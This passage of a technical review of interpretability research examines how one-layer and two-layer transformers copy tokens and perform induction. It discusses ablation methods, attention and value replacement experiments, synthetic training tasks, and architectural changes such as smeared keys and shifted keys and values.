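The last column adapts a scale from *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), a study of how four larger models judge statements true or false. On this scale, every replacement is a dose of the signal that distinguishes a text from its opposite. A dose of +1 is the original signal, −1 is the signal from the opposite text, and 0 is halfway between. Here the opposite text is the one with "Jensen", so halfway is 0.6 and the dose is the head's contribution minus 0.6, divided by 3. Experimenters who replace the contribution with zero or an average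 do not choose the dose, which depends on the data.

The most useful replacement for a copying head's output is probably its average over texts that end in the same current token but don't contain the token being copied. This keeps the head's usual bigram information, and in this example it gives the same 2.1-logit effect as removing "Obama" from the text. Averaging over texts that often contain "Obama" halves the measured effect. Using the output from the "Jensen" text exaggerates it, because the replacement introduces a competing name.

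The same problem affects experiments on full-size models. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the parts that its method had identified as responsible for a prediction and replaced the outputs of all the others. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were outputs from other inputs. Using zeros also removed the effect of parts that opposed the prediction, so the correct logit could end up higher than in the intact model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether sets of model parts work better on the kind of input used to find them. It found a small but statistically significant advantage in every model when the replacements were outputs from other inputs, no significant advantage when they were averages, and none at all when they were zeros. An effect of removing a head is therefore more convincing if it appears with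 several kinds of replacement.

### The normalisation divisor

Removing a head also changes S. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived the effect for a head with nothing after it except the final normalisation, which is the situation of every head in a one-layer model:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

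S′ is the divisor after the removal. The same formula holds for the lead of one token over another. Suppose a head contributes 0.2 of a 6.6 lead, and S/S′ is 1.05. Zeroing the head then raises the lead to 1.05 × 6.4, or 6.72, even though the head was supporting it.

Rushing and Nanda found such reversals in Pythia-160M. They looked at the 2% of tokens where one head in the last layer contributed most to the correct logit. S/S′ was above 1 for all of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with zero, for 98.75% when it was replaced with the average, and for 90.66% when it was replaced with the head's output on another text. Their explanation is that a head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter.

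They suggest either not replacing the head's output with zero or holding the normalization divisor fixed. Holding the divisor fixed measures the head's own contribution, while recomputing it shows what the model would predict after the head's output is changed. The fixed divisor is better for deciding whether a head copies, and in a one-layer model it gives the same answer as splitting the logits exactly into each component's contribution.

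### Can other heads compensate?

In deeper models, removing a head often has less effect than its contribution suggests. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2 because later layers supply the other 0.3. *Copy Suppression* reports that ablating three heads that copy names in GPT-2 Small changes the contributions of many later heads. Some of these copy the name themselves, while others suppress it less once the copying heads are gone.

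Ahmad and colleagues argue that such changes need not be a special response to damage. They varied the signal from one or two important neurons in small steps and measured how much each of 81 later parts of the model contributed to the output. For 68 of these parts, the contribution changed reliably and roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of those opposed the signal. On this account, a part that opposed the signal in the intact model stops opposing it when the signal disappears.

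In a one-layer model, no head can compensate for the removal of another, because heads in the same layer don't read each other's output. Suppose one head adds 4 logits to the lead of "Obama" and a second head subtracts 2.8, for a net gain of 1.2. If the second head is in a later layer and subtracts 70% of what the first head adds, removing the first head also removes the subtraction, so the lead falls by only 1.2. If both heads are in the same layer, the second computes its −2.8 from the tokens alone, so removing the first head lowers the lead by the full 4 logits, apart from any change in the divisor.

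Heads in the same layer can still do the same job, and measuring the loss can then hide their importance. For example, two copying heads might each favour the right token over its only serious rival by 5 logits, while the direct path favours neither token.

| Heads present | Lead of the right token | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 0.00005 |
| Either one alone | 5 | 0.007 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.69 |

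Removing either head alone barely changes the loss while the other is present, even though each contributes 5 logits regardless of the other. Several heads in the 2021 models copy, so an experimenter who measures only the loss should remove them as a group as well as one at a time.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup parts by comparing the effect of removing a part before and after the main parts are removed. In a one-layer model with a fixed divisor, this comparison would find no backups if the effect were measured on the logits, because no head's contribution depends on another's. If the effect were measured on the loss, either head in the table would count as a backup for the other.

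Measures of how much a model uses its context can also mislead when different parts of the model help predict the same tokens. Olsson and colleagues found that, for most heads other than induction heads, removing the head made loss improve more between the 50th and 500th tokens. They suggest that some tokens can be predicted both from context and in other ways, so damaging those other ways makes early predictions worse and leaves more for context to improve later. A larger improvement after removing a head therefore does not mean that the head was preventing the model from using context.

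### The term-importance procedure

Instead of removing heads one at a time, an experimenter can measure what all of them contribute together. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues published a procedure that groups the terms of the path expansion by how many heads they pass through:

1. Run the model and record every head's attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream instead. Record the loss.
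3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3 to include paths through more and more heads.

The difference between successive losses measures how much the paths through one more head improve the prediction. Elhage and colleagues used this to check whether heads in a two-layer model pass information through the value vectors of later heads. They found that such paths had only a small effect and concluded that work on two-layer attention-only models should focus on the direct path and the individual heads. Because the procedure fixes the attention patterns, it does not measure effects on where later heads attend, and induction depends on those effects.

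In a one-layer model, step 2 gives the loss of the direct path alone, and step 3 restores the complete model, so the procedure ends there. Fixing the attention patterns makes no difference because the heads compute them from the embeddings.

The fall in loss between these two runs measures how much the heads help in total, which may include supplying corpus bigrams that the direct path lacks as well as using context. A stricter comparison replaces each head's output with its average over many texts ending in the same current token. This produces a bigram table that includes what the heads add on average for each token, so any further improvement in the intact model must come from using earlier tokens.

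### Replacing the value at the source

None of these removals establishes that a head passes on the identity of the token it reads. A more direct test keeps the attention weights fixed and replaces the value vector at one source position with that of another token. In a one-layer model, replacing "Obama" with "Jensen" at position j changes the logit of every token c by

A_ij [M(c, Jensen) − M(c, Obama)] / S

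where M is the head's OV circuit and S is held fixed. If the head copies, "Jensen" gains and "Obama" loses. In the running example, the head's contribution to the lead from this position changes from +3.0 to −3.0.

This has an advantage over changing the text, where "Jensen" might draw less attention than "Obama" and so leave more for the other tokens. With fixed attention, any change must come from the value. The test also rules out several explanations that a simple removal cannot:

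- A head that raises all names whenever it reads a name leaves the balance between "Obama" and "Jensen" unchanged.
- A head that stores "Israel … K nes" stops raising "nes" when the value of "France" replaces that of "Israel", but does not start raising "France".
- A head that affects "Obama" only because the earlier "Obama" draws attention away from "Barack" adds nothing from that position, so it does not start raising "Jensen" either.

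Some copying heads make the rest of a split word more likely, rather than the source token itself. For these heads, the experimenter has to check whether the matching fragment becomes more likely, as "alph" does when the source token is " Ralph".

The formula uses only the OV circuit and the recorded attention, so running the experiment on a one-layer model mainly checks the calculation. The calculation is still useful on ordinary text because it weights each OV entry by the attention the source token receives. It does not show whether the head would have attended to "Jensen". The experimenter can test that by replacing the key at the source position and leaving the value unchanged. If the head copies only plausible tokens, an implausible token's key should draw much less attention from "Barack".

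### Copying or detecting repetition?

In October 2026, *Copying Before Suppression* used source replacement to investigate a temporary failure of the Pythia language models at indirect object identification. Early in training, the models ranked the repeated name above the correct one, which appears only once. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names in only 31.7% of prompts.

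The researchers selected heads whose removal improved the answer and replaced those heads' outputs at the last position with averages over separate prompts in which no name was repeated. They used averages because outputs from a single prompt could have improved the answer merely by introducing another name. The replacement increased the correct name's lead over the repeated name in all four models, so the heads had been shifting the models' predictions towards the wrong answer.

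But heads that detected repetition and favoured whichever name was repeated would have had the same effect. To separate this from copying, the researchers replaced the selected heads' value vectors at the first mention of the repeated name. The new vectors came from a prompt with the other name in that position. The original prompt's tokens stayed the same, so it still contained the repetition.

| Pythia model | Heads replaced | Change in the correct name's lead with average outputs | Change in the repeated name's logit with new values | Change in the substituted name's logit with new values |
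|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, retrained | 12 | +0.180 | −0.478 | +0.550 |
| 160M | 21 | +0.804 | −2.025 | +2.257 |
| 410M | 17 | +0.285 | −0.732 | +0.754 |
| 1B | 22 | +0.381 | −0.364 | +0.417 |

In every model, the heads' support shifted to the substituted name. This is strong evidence that the selected heads together carry the name's identity, but it does not establish that each head copies.

These models have 12 to 24 layers. Their value vectors can contain information that earlier layers collected, and later layers can react to the replacement, so the changes in the table include indirect effects. Source replacement is easier to interpret in a one-layer model, which has no earlier or later layers. The value at a position depends only on the token there, so it cannot contain a signal that the name has appeared twice. Repetition affects a head only through the attention that the two mentions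 receive together.

### Replacing the attention pattern

An experimenter can also test a description of where a head attends by making the head follow that description exactly. In 2022, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported such a test in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He worked with two-layer attention-only models, replaced one head's attention scores with an idealised version, and calculated

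share recovered = (loss without the head − loss with idealised attention) / (loss without the head − original loss)

Making the previous-token head attend exactly one position back recovered 99% of the loss difference. Making the induction head attend to the first token and to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current token recovered about 65%, and including matches of two consecutive tokens recovered a further 10%. The standard description of a previous-token head was therefore almost complete by this measure, but about a quarter of the induction head's benefit depended on something else.

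The Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested a similar description more strictly in another two-layer model. It restricted which information could reach the induction heads and took everything else from an unrelated text, rather than prescribing an attention pattern. On positions where induction is often useful, the original loss was 0.160, and replacing the induction heads' outputs with those from other texts raised it to 0.213. Restricting the heads to the information used in the textbook account of induction recovered only 35% of that difference. Allowing them to use the last three tokens, and information from first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token, raised this to 91%.

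The post's 35% and Scherlis's 65% are not comparable, because the post restricted the head's queries, keys and values together, while Scherlis left the values alone. Most of the information lost under the post's restriction came through the first layer. A head in a one-layer model gets no input from an earlier layer, so a description of its attention only has to cover the tokens and their positions.

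For a copying head in one layer, Scherlis's method could compare several idealised patterns while leaving the OV circuit unchanged:

- equal attention to all earlier tokens, which would be copying without a gate
- more attention to tokens that often follow the current token in the training text, with a default token for texts that contain none
- attention to the current token only, which would make the head a bigram table
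- attention to the token after the previous occurrence of the current token, which would be induction

If the second pattern recovers 80% of the loss difference and equal attention recovers 20%, the QK circuit's preference for plausible tokens matters a lot. Copying helps most where the direct path is uncertain, so a better version of the second pattern would use how much more often a token follows the current one when that token has already appeared in the text. This version has many more parameters than "attend one position back", so the experimenter should fit it on separate texts.

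A similar replacement can test the OV circuit. Keeping only the circuit's diagonal lets each source token affect only its own logit. If this recovers most of the loss difference, the head helps mainly by repeating exact tokens, and less by raising the logits of similar words or completing split names.

On ordinary text, the induction pattern may also recover part of the loss for a head that only copies, so the comparison should again focus on positions where the next token has appeared before but never directly after the current token.

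## What do small models learn from artificial sequences?

In natural text, corpus bigrams, copying, induction and topic often favour the same next token. A researcher who trains a small model on artificial sequences can separate these influences, because the generating program determines which tokens depend only on the current token and which depend on the earlier text. The researcher can also calculate the best possible loss for each strategy and compare the model's loss with it. But artificial sequences have regularities of their own, and a model may learn one that the researcher did not intend.

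### Fixed pairs and pairs that change

Bietti and colleagues put both kinds of prediction into every sequence. They took character frequencies and bigram statistics from a small file of Shakespeare's writing, which has 65 different characters, and used them to generate sequences of 256 characters. In each sequence, a few "trigger" characters were exceptions to these bigram statistics. The program picked a random output character for each trigger, and that character followed the trigger every time in that sequence. For example, "a" might always be followed by "b" in one sequence and by "q" in the next.

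Corpus bigrams predict the ordinary characters as well as any method can, but they don't help predict the outputs, where a random guess among 65 characters is right 1.5% of the time. Induction predicts the outputs correctly from a trigger's second occurrence onwards, so Bietti and colleagues measured accuracy only from there. A two-layer model was right more than 99% of the time when the triggers were the same characters in every sequence, and about 95% of the time when the triggers also varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

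That is far above 1.5%, so the one-layer model must have used the earlier text. Bietti and colleagues suggest that a single layer has difficulty with interactions among three tokens, but they do not report what strategy it learned. Copying could explain much of the result. Suppose three triggers make up 15%, 9% and 6% of a sequence. Each output appears at least as often as its trigger, so an output that is rare in Shakespeare is unusually common in the sequence. A model that predicts the most common trigger's output after all three triggers is right half the time, without matching each output to its trigger.

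The two-layer models learned different versions of induction depending on the data. With fixed triggers, the second layer's head looked for earlier matches only when the current character was one of the triggers from training, so an induction test that repeated other characters would have missed this behavior. With varying triggers, the head responded to every repeated character, and the model had to choose between the character it retrieved and the usual bigram prediction.

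The model often chose the retrieved character when that character was an unlikely continuation. This makes sense because an unlikely pair is a sign of a trigger. Suppose 5% of characters are triggers and "z" normally follows "e" 0.1% of the time. If "z" follows the first "e" in a sequence, the probability that "e" is a trigger rises to about 45%. If "z" also follows the second "e", the probability rises above 99.8%.

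### Copying comes before matching

The two-layer model in that comparison also had MLP layers. Bietti and colleagues then trained a simpler two-layer model without MLP layers, using fixed random embeddings and only the predictable outputs as targets. It still reached nearly perfect accuracy, so two attention layers are enough for this part of the task.

Freezing some of the simpler model's matrices for the first 300 training steps showed which weights have to learn first. While the second layer's output matrix was frozen, the attention weights learned nothing. When only the output matrix was trained, it correctly learned to link each source character to a prediction of that same character, even with attention spread almost evenly over the text.

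The OV circuit can start learning to copy while attention is still uniform. When a trigger comes up again, its output must already be somewhere in the text, whereas any other character appears only as often as usual. The average over the whole text therefore contains slightly more of the right answer, and gradient descent strengthens the diagonal of the OV circuit. At this stage the model's predictions depend on which characters have occurred but not on their order, and they are poor. Training later adjusts the attention weights to focus on the relevant positions.

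In this setting, copying is the first half of induction, and a single layer can learn that half on its own. A copying OV circuit early in training is weak evidence that induction will follow, because the circuit forms whether or not the model has a second layer to do the matching.

Bietti and colleagues trained all parts of the simplified model together, including a feed-forward layer for the ordinary characters. The model learned the corpus bigrams faster than induction. Induction developed more slowly when there were fewer triggers, when the triggers were rare, and when they varied between sequences. The first layer learned to attend to the previous character much sooner at early positions than at late ones, probably because most triggers first appear near the start. A test that uses only short texts could therefore overestimate a partly trained model.

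Accuracy also depended on how the training outputs were chosen. A model trained on outputs drawn from the Shakespeare bigrams was less accurate when the test outputs were unusual, while a model trained on outputs drawn uniformly did well on both usual and unusual ones. Training on text whose context mostly agrees with the corpus bigrams may therefore produce weaker in-context prediction, even in a model with enough layers for it.

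### Counting tokens or counting pairs

In the task of *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, corpus bigrams are almost useless for prediction. Each training sequence is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each sequence has its own table of these probabilities, drawn uniformly at random from all possible tables. Across sequences, repeats are somewhat more common than switches, because a symbol that tends to repeat fills more of its sequence. A stored bigram table can capture only this pattern. With two symbols, about 59% of neighbouring pairs are repeats, and using this lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.68 nats.

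Most of the sequences were 100 symbols long and used two or three distinct symbols. In the sequence "A B A A B A", the current token is the final A, and three strategies give different predictions.

| Strategy | Evidence it uses | P(A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | none | 50% | 50% |
| Token frequencies in the sequence | four As, two Bs | 67% | 33% |
| In-context bigrams | after earlier As: one A, two Bs | 40% | 60% |

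The last row adds one to each count before dividing. This gives the best estimate when all tables are equally likely beforehand, and it keeps the model from assigning zero probability to a pair that has not yet appeared in the sequence.

Two-layer attention-only models went through these strategies in order. They began with uniform guesses and quickly moved to predicting from token frequencies. The loss then stayed nearly flat for a long time before dropping sharply to almost the best possible value. By the end, the first layer had a previous-token head and the second had an induction head. The same stages appeared in ten training runs with different random seeds, though at slightly different times.

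One-layer models stopped at the second stage. Neither adding MLPs nor changing how the model represents position helped, and training for eight times as long brought no notable improvement. Predicting from token frequencies requires only copying without a gate. This is probably the experiment that most clearly separates copying from induction, because corpus bigrams can contribute very little and each strategy has a known loss.

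The frequency stage seems to delay induction. Two-layer models learned in-context bigrams faster when they were trained on chains in which both symbols are equally common, so that counting them is no better than guessing. This was true even when the models were tested on the original kind of chain.

### A plateau or a limit?

The one-layer models never did better than predicting from token frequencies, while the two-layer models stayed at that level for a while and then improved. Because a flat loss curve looks the same in both cases, an experimenter who stopped too early would have concluded that neither could do induction.

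In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) explain why the two-layer models stall during training. They proved that the gradient of the loss almost vanishes when a model predicts correctly from n-grams (runs of n tokens, such as bigrams or trigrams) that are shorter than the data require. Training slows there, even though better weights exist.

For example, suppose a chain has two symbols, A and B, and the next symbol is A 90% of the time after an A and 40% of the time after a B. A then makes up 80% of a long sequence, so a model that uses only token frequencies gives A a probability of 80% at every position.

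| Current token | Share of positions | True P(A next) | Model's P(A next) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 80% | −10 points |
| B | 20% | 40% | 80% | +40 points |

The errors cancel, because 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 40 = 0. To improve, the model has to change its predictions differently after A and after B. At the weights that Varre and colleagues analyse, small changes either shift the prediction in the same way after both symbols or do not affect it, so gradient descent gets almost no signal. The proof applies to a simplified two-layer attention-only model, and the gradient reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights.

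Varre and colleagues also trained this model on sequences of 32 tokens with five possible values, where each token depended on the previous two. The first layer had two heads. Both attended evenly to all earlier tokens at first, then mainly to the previous token, and the loss levelled off at each stage. Late in training, one head began attending to the token two positions back, and the model could then use trigrams.

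This theory explains plateaus that end, so it cannot show that a one-layer model will never leave one. The evidence for that comes from the longer training runs and the proofs about what one layer can compute. The reordering proof is exact for a layer without position information. For a layer with position information, the evidence is mainly experimental, because the 2024 lower bound is too loose to apply to sequences of 100 tokens.

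### Matching more than one token

Predicting natural language often requires matching more than the current token. With in-context trigrams, for instance, the last two tokens determine which earlier positions are relevant. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* reports that attention-only models with three heads per layer learned in-context trigrams, while models with one head per layer never got beyond bigrams.

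*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each can match a history of any fixed length if an MLP and layer normalisation come between them.

1. At every position, the first head gives a quarter of its attention to the previous token and three quarters to the one before that. The unequal weights record the order, so "A B" gives 0.75 A + 0.25 B, while "B A" gives 0.75 B + 0.25 A.
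2. The MLP makes a second record at each position by dropping the older token and adding the current one.
3. The second head compares the new record at the current position with the first kind of record at every earlier position. It attends wherever the two are the same, which is directly after each earlier occurrence of the last two tokens.

A model trained on chains with a history of three tokens developed a similar pattern. Its first-layer attention increased with distance over the previous three positions and was zero beyond them.

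A single layer can carry out step 1, so it can pass an ordered record of the last few tokens to the logits. But it cannot compare that record with the records at earlier positions, because it has already used its attention to make them. The paper relies on the 2024 lower bound for the limits of one layer and does not add a new one.

### Copying from a fixed distance

A single layer can do one kind of copying that depends on order. A head with position information can attend to the token a fixed number of places back, whatever that token is, and raise its logit. Like the "copy head" in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, this head performs a fixed shift, without selecting plausible tokens or searching for a match.

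The chains in which both symbols are equally common show why training might favour such a shift. Let a be the probability that a symbol repeats, with every value of a equally likely. The next token is the same as the previous token if the sequence repeats twice or switches twice, which has probability a² + (1 − a)². Averaged over all values of a, this is two thirds. The same calculation for other distances gives:

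| Source token | Chance that the next token is the same |
|---|---|
| Current token | 50% |
| One position back | 67% |
| Two positions back | 50% |
| Three positions back | 60% |

Training raises a head's score for source tokens that help more than the head's average, so a copying head would attend more to the previous token. Predicting a repeat of that token with probability two thirds lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.64 nats. Predicting with the exact value of a would lower it to 0.50. A single layer could therefore do better than predictions from token frequencies on these chains without any matching, and an experimenter who saw only the lower loss might mistake this for weak induction.

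*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* reports the same preference for odd distances in the first layer of two-layer models. The preference appears shortly before induction does, even though the finished induction mechanism needs only the previous token. The paper's analysis traces the preference to averages like those in the table.

### Repeating blocks of random tokens

An informal experiment, published online by June 2026 without peer review, found that a single layer used a broader positional shortcut. It tested whether induction needs two layers or only two heads that work one after the other. Each training sequence repeated a random block of 16 to 48 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 256. The author compared three models by their induction scores and their loss on the second half of each sequence.

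| Model | Can a later head use an earlier head's output? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, two heads in parallel | No | Loss levels off near 2.8; induction score about 0.06 |
| The same layer with its heads in sequence | Yes | Induction forms slightly earlier than with two layers, but stays less precise |
| Two layers | Yes | Induction becomes sharp and the loss falls almost to zero |

The parallel model's loss began at about 5.7 nats, close to the 5.55 of a uniform guess. A loss of 2.8 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 6%, or 1 in 16, for the right token. A model that predicted only from the set of tokens in the block would have a loss of about 3.4 nats if all block lengths were equally common and no token repeated within a block. The parallel model must therefore have also used some information about order or position.

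In its attention maps, both heads spread their attention over a broad band of positions roughly one block back, which suggests that this information came from the tokens in that band. With blocks of 16 to 48 tokens, the right source token is always between 15 and 47 positions back, so such a band usually includes it. A head that attended equally to those 33 positions would put about 3% of its attention on the nearest correct one. The measured score of 0.06 is higher than that but much too low for reliable matching.

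The parallel model's OV circuit still copied tokens. Attending to a token raised that token's logit, and many of the circuit's eigenvalues were positive. Unlike in the other two models, the QK circuit had no clear diagonal linking a token to its earlier occurrence. The model could copy a token it attended to, but could only roughly locate the right one.

The author calls the sequential version a one-layer model but accepts that readers may disagree. Its second head reads the residual stream after the first head has added its output, so the model performs two attention steps, as a two-layer model does. Its success is consistent with the limits on an ordinary layer and supports the view that induction requires one head to use another's output, whether or not the two heads are in separate layers.

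The experiment shows less clearly why the two-layer model did better. The author attributes this to layer normalisation between the two heads, which would give the second one a cleaner input. This is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of normalisation, for example by adding it between the sequential heads.

One reader objected that the data did not require induction. Each sequence is periodic, so a model could predict everything after the first block by inferring the block's length and remembering its contents. The author agreed that an ideal algorithm could do this, but replied that the experiment was about which mechanism the model used. The author also examined attention patterns, induction scores and ablations, because a purely positional shortcut should look different from a head that matches tokens.

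The reply is only partly convincing. On periodic data, a head that attends back by the right fixed distance can have the same attention map and induction score as an induction head. Two other findings are better evidence. The diagonal in the QK circuit shows that the successful models compare token identities. Corrupting the input to the keys also raised the loss more than corrupting the input to the queries or values, which fits induction because induction relies on the keys to carry information about preceding tokens. Inserting random filler into the second copy of a block would test the objection directly.

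The objection does not hold for the ordinary one-layer model. To infer the block's length, the model would have to find how far back the current token last occurred, and no other head in the same layer could use that result to decide where to attend.

### A task without a vocabulary

In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) designed a task that a model cannot solve by copying from a fixed distance or memorising pairs. The model reads vectors of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution instead of tokens. The last vector, the query, is a noisy version of one earlier vector at a random position, possibly after a fixed linear transformation. The model must output the vector that came directly after the matching one, also with possible noise and a fixed transformation. No vector recurs in another sequence, so there are no bigrams to memorise. The matching vector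 has the same statistics as all the others, so the model can identify it only by its resemblance to the query.

The answer is a vector, so the loss is the squared distance between it and the model's output. In a two-layer transformer reading eight vectors of 16 numbers each, the loss stayed flat and then fell suddenly. As it fell, the first layer's attention settled on the previous position and the second layer's on the vector after the match. Gonon and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 2 to 32 layers and with sequences of up to 1,024 vectors. Some poor training settings delayed the change or prevented the model from learning the task, but every model that solved the task had heads with both attention patterns.

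The learned mechanism also worked on other data. Gonon and colleagues froze the attention blocks of a trained model and attached new input and output layers for Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The model had to classify a character from a few labelled examples. It reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed to train the whole model from scratch. This is good evidence that the heads had learned to match and copy in general, beyond the statistics of the random vectors.

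They describe a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer as the smallest that can implement this circuit, and their experiments on depth began at two layers. A calculation suggests that an ordinary single layer would gain little. One head could find the matching vector, because the query resembles it, but would then retrieve that vector when the task requires the next one. It could instead spread its attention evenly over all possible answers. In the simplest version of the task, without noise or transformations, this lowers the squared error by one-seventh for eight vectors and by about 0.1% for 1,024 vectors, compared with always outputting zero.

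With random tokens, knowing which 32 of 256 tokens are in a block can lower the loss from 5.55 to 3.47 nats without any matching. On the vector task, by contrast, copying alone barely lowers the loss, so the task is a strict test of induction but a poor way to detect a layer that only copies.

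## Which changes to a single layer make induction possible?

Muşat and colleagues point out that in the pattern "A B … A", B and the second A initially share no information. A second layer can link them, but it also adds weights and lets heads combine in many other ways. A cleaner experiment keeps the single layer and changes only what its keys contain. If the altered layer learns induction and the ordinary one does not, the ordinary layer probably fails because its keys contain nothing about the preceding token.

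### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues made this change in 2022 and called the result a "smeared key" architecture. Each head mixes every key with the key from the position before it:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here α is one trainable number per head, and σ(α) = 1/(1 + e^−α) is the sigmoid function, which keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. The first token has no predecessor, so its key does not change. Queries and values also stay the same. In a layer with 12 heads, this adds 12 numbers to about 2.4 million weights, so the increase in size can't explain any new ability.

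Suppose the text is "A B C A" with a start marker in front, and a head's QK circuit gives the current token A a score of 10 with a key made entirely of A and 0 with any other token's key. The scores then depend on the mixing weight.

| Source token | Tokens in its key | Score, σ(α) = 1 | Score, σ(α) = 0.5 | Score, σ(α) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | start marker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | A, start marker | 10 | 5 | 1 |
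| B | B, A | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| C | C, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A (current) | A, C | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Attention on B | | 0.002% | 33% | 99.9% |

A weight of 1 gives an ordinary layer, in which the head finds only other copies of A. With equal mixing, A and the token after A get the same score, so the two As together get twice as much attention as B. At a weight of 0.1, nearly all the attention goes to B, and a copying OV circuit then raises the logit of B. The start marker matters because without it A would be the first token, its unmixed key would score 10, and B would get only 27% of the attention.

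Each head has its own mixing weight α, so one head can learn a low α for induction while another keeps a high α and copies plausible tokens as before.

The change also removes a premise of both earlier impossibility proofs. The reordering proof relied on each source token having the same key in "A B C D A" and "A D C B A", but with smeared keys, the key at B contains A in the first text and C in the second. In the communication proof, Alice could work out her half of the attention without knowing Bob's number. She can no longer do this because the key of each of her bits now includes the token Bob placed just before it.

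### The training curves

Olsson and colleagues trained smeared-key models with one and two layers, each alongside an ordinary model trained the same way. The models had 12 heads per layer and read about 10 billion tokens of mixed text. They saved 200 snapshots of each model during training and tracked its in-context learning score, the difference in loss between the 500th and 50th tokens.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" stated in advance what different hypotheses predicted. If induction heads are the main source of the abrupt improvement in deeper models, a one-layer model with smeared keys should show the same improvement. If induction is one of several major causes, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time.

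| Layers | Ordinary keys | Smeared keys |
|---|---|---|
| One | No abrupt improvement; the score stays small | Abrupt improvement |
| Two | Abrupt improvement | Abrupt improvement, earlier in training |

This is much better evidence than the contrast between one and two layers, which Olsson and colleagues considered weak because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many ways. But they trained each model only once. They concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning, and cautioned that larger models might also use other mechanisms.

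Olsson and colleagues considered basic copying heads the only plausible source of in-context learning in two-layer attention-only models besides induction heads. Ordinary one-layer models also have copying heads, but their in-context learning score stays small, so copying alone probably does not produce the large improvement seen in two-layer models.

Copying can still matter in a one-layer model, because the score measures only the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. If copying a name from the first sentence lowers the loss equally at both tokens, the score stays the same.

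### Shifting keys and values

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, extended the idea to values:

k̂_j = α₁ k_j + α₂ k_{j−1}

v̂_j = β₁ v_j + β₂ v_{j−1}

Each head learns the four coefficients, which can be negative and need not sum to one. Induction requires α₁ = 0, α₂ = 1, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0. With these values, the head compares the current token with the token before each source token, but copies the source token itself.

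Xu and colleagues proved that one such head can compute induction exactly with half the width of a known two-layer construction. The proof is short because they define induction as a softmax over matches between the current token and each source token's predecessor, with a small preference for recent matches, which is the formula the shifted head computes. The head picks out a single match only when the scores are sharp enough, and the proof assumes unlimited numerical precision.

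Xu and colleagues tested whether training finds this solution. They generated random sequences in which a repeated token always had the same successor, using a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. The models were similar to Meta's Llama models and included MLP layers.

- A one-layer ordinary model had difficulty learning induction.
- A one-layer model with shifting learned it perfectly, and much faster than a two-layer ordinary model.
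- Increasing the ordinary model to four layers did not make it learn faster than two.

With the residual stream reduced to eight dimensions, the ordinary two-layer model learned very poorly, and the one-layer shifted model did better with half as many parameters.

In a second task, used as a control, the models had to memorise about 200 pairs of tokens and the fixed token that followed each pair. Shifting made no difference on this task, so its advantage on the induction task is unlikely to come from better memory for fixed sequences.

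Xu and colleagues also trained full-size language models. After 500 billion tokens, a model with 2.9 billion parameters averaged 38.6% on eight benchmarks with shifting and 36.5% without it. After 200 billion tokens, models with 19 billion parameters averaged 38.8% and 38.1%. They ran most experiments only once, on private data. However, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in five pairs of runs with different random seeds, and in every pair the model with shifting had a lower training loss than the one without it.

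Xu and colleagues take these gains as implicit evidence that induction is important for language modelling. The 2.9-billion-parameter model's learned coefficients make this less certain. In the table, "own" means the coefficient for a position's own key or value is larger than the coefficient for the previous position's.

| | Mostly own key | Mostly previous key |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly own value | 50 | 17 |
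| Mostly previous value | 9 | 52 |

Only 17 of the 128 key–value pairs lean towards the combination that induction requires. In 102 pairs, the key and value come mainly from the same token. Removing the shift of the values also made a smaller model worse, although induction does not need that shift. Full-size models have enough layers for ordinary induction heads, so some of the benefit may well come from other uses of neighbouring tokens.

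### Short convolutions

A short convolution replaces each vector with a weighted sum of itself and a few vectors before it. Smeared keys are a convolution over two positions. *On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies learned convolutions to queries, keys and values. It tests associative recall, a form of induction in which the current token has exactly one earlier occurrence.

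Delaying the keys by one position is provably enough for a single layer to solve the induction task, even without position vectors, because the delay supplies all the information about order that the layer needs. With longer filters on both queries and keys, one layer can match the last several tokens instead of only the current one.

On a version of the task with many queries per sequence, one-layer models with convolutions outperformed two-layer baselines at every length tested. Li and colleagues also trained models on sequences of 128 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The one-layer convolutional model kept its perfect accuracy, while ordinary attention models got worse, which the researchers attribute to those models' position encodings.

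Research on recurrent language models led to the same construction. These models compress earlier text into a state of fixed size, and they perform much worse without a short convolution. *Test-time regression* (2025) offers a partial explanation by showing that using the previous token as the key and the current token as the value lets one layer store and retrieve pairs of adjacent tokens.

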